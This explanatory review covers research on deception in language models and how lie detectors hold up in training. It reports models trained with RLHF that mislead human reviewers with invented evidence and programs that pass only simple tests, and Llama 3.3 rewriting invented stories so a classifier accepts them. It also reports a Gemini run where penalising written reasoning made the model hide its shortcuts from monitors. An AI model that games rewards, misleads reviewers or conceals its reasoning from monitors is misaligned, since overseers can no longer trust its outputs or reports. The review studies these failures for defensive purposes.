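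DolusChat is an easy setting in other ways. The evidence of a lie is always in the conversation, every comparison pairs a truthful response with a deceptive one, and none of the models reasons at length before answering. The results are good evidence that a detector can improve training when its data match the task, but weaker evidence about lies that contradict only a model's internal beliefs.

### When people are the filter

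A falsehood can also survive because it convinces a human reviewer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference learning. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

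| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the story model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

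Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the incorrect programs. Similar probes had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. But the best probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

Success on deliberate deception therefore does not guarantee success on errors that ordinary training produces. The comparison is between two different models, so it can't establish whether training made the errors harder for the probe to detect. The programming model also may not have represented its programs as wrong, in which case there would be no deliberate deception for the probe to detect.

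*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identifies serious problems with the story experiments. The reward model was never given the story, and the model being trained was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. Training therefore had almost no way to reward correct answers, though it could still reward persuasive arguments.

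When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They reran only the setup with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests with people. A smaller share of the programming prompts was also cut short. So the original experiments are reasonable evidence of what happens when a reviewer cannot check the facts, but weak evidence that RLHF usually makes models misleading.

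### Lies rewritten to look true

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tests selection more directly. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote short personal stories, some true and some invented, so that a text classifier would misclassify them. Both had access to the classifier's results as they worked. The classifier had classified all the original stories correctly with high confidence.

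| Rewritten by | Invented stories caught | True stories accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 48% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9% | 96% | 0.77 |

Llama was very good at making invented stories look true but almost never made true ones look invented. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that it made the same generic changes to every story, ones the classifier associates with truth. This would explain why the classifier's AUROC was higher on Llama's rewrites than on people's, even though it caught far fewer of the invented stories. If rewriting makes every story look more truthful, a classifier with a fixed threshold will miss more invented stories, but it can still rank true stories above invented ones to some extent.

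The effect on ranking was still large. The published AUROC before rewriting was 0.86 on the whole test set, but it must have been 1.0 on the stories chosen for rewriting, since the classifier had judged them all correctly.

The direction of the bias also depends on the detector's training data. Machine paraphrasing made this classifier more likely to accept a story, but it made Su and colleagues' fake-news detectors more likely to reject one. Because these were human stories, the experiment is evidence about detectors that rely on style, not about probes or checks against documents.

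### A penalty on written reasoning

Selection pressure can also arise by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

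Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only what the model wrote about shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

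In a comparable run, the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts, though the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

In Google's run, a monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and at most 64% at the end. Taking a shortcut is not the same as making a false statement, but the result matters for lie detectors that read written reasoning. A judge of this kind did best on trained lies in Cooney and colleagues' tests.

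### How far safeguards help

One safeguard is to choose a threshold with very high recall, which worked in the DolusChat experiments when the detector's training data matched the task. In the opening example, raising recall from 90% to 99% would leave two false answers instead of 20. But if the false positive rate rose to 50%, the filter would discard 400 of the 800 true answers. The detector trained on MASK had roughly that false positive rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 99% recall.

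False alarms may be tolerable when a detector is used for training. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a cheaper version of SOLiD that penalises every flagged response, honest or not, without sending it to a reviewer. Even with the MASK detector's many false alarms, this version did not make the models more deceptive. However, they did not measure how either version affected the models' wider abilities. The more basic problem is that the 99% recall was measured on lies collected before training, and a model may learn to tell different ones.

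Developers can also keep a separate detector that plays no part in filtering or training. Suppose it has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and is run on the 780 answers that passed the first filter. If its misses are unrelated to the first detector's, it will catch 16 of the 20 remaining errors and flag 38 true answers. The formula for estimating an error rate then gives the correct answer:

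(54/780 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 2.6%

If the two detectors miss mostly the same kinds of falsehood, the second might catch only four of the errors. The same calculation would then give about 0.5%, a fifth of the true rate. A separate detector is therefore useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

Training a fresh copy of the same detector may not achieve this. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their probe on the activations of the finished models, and the rate of undetected deception hardly changed. This suggests that the models had not learned to hide a signal that a new probe of the same type could recover, but it also means that the new probe added little protection. GPT-4o was a more independent check because it judged the responses themselves, not the model's activations, and its verdicts did not affect the rewards. It was not fully independent,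 though, because it was one of three models that Cundy and Gleave had used to create DolusChat. The test detector also becomes part of the selection if a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms.

A false answer is less likely to pass on style alone when it is checked against outside evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a reviewer's approval, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Checking a random sample of accepted answers against evidence also estimates the error rate without depending on which errors a detector misses. In the opening example, checking 200 of the 780 accepted answers would turn up about five errors.

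However, the evidence has to cover enough of the task. Wen and colleagues' programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, but the reward in the main experiment used only the two simplest. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the human evaluators devised, but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training had passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators could reject it more easily because it failed the first test they tried.
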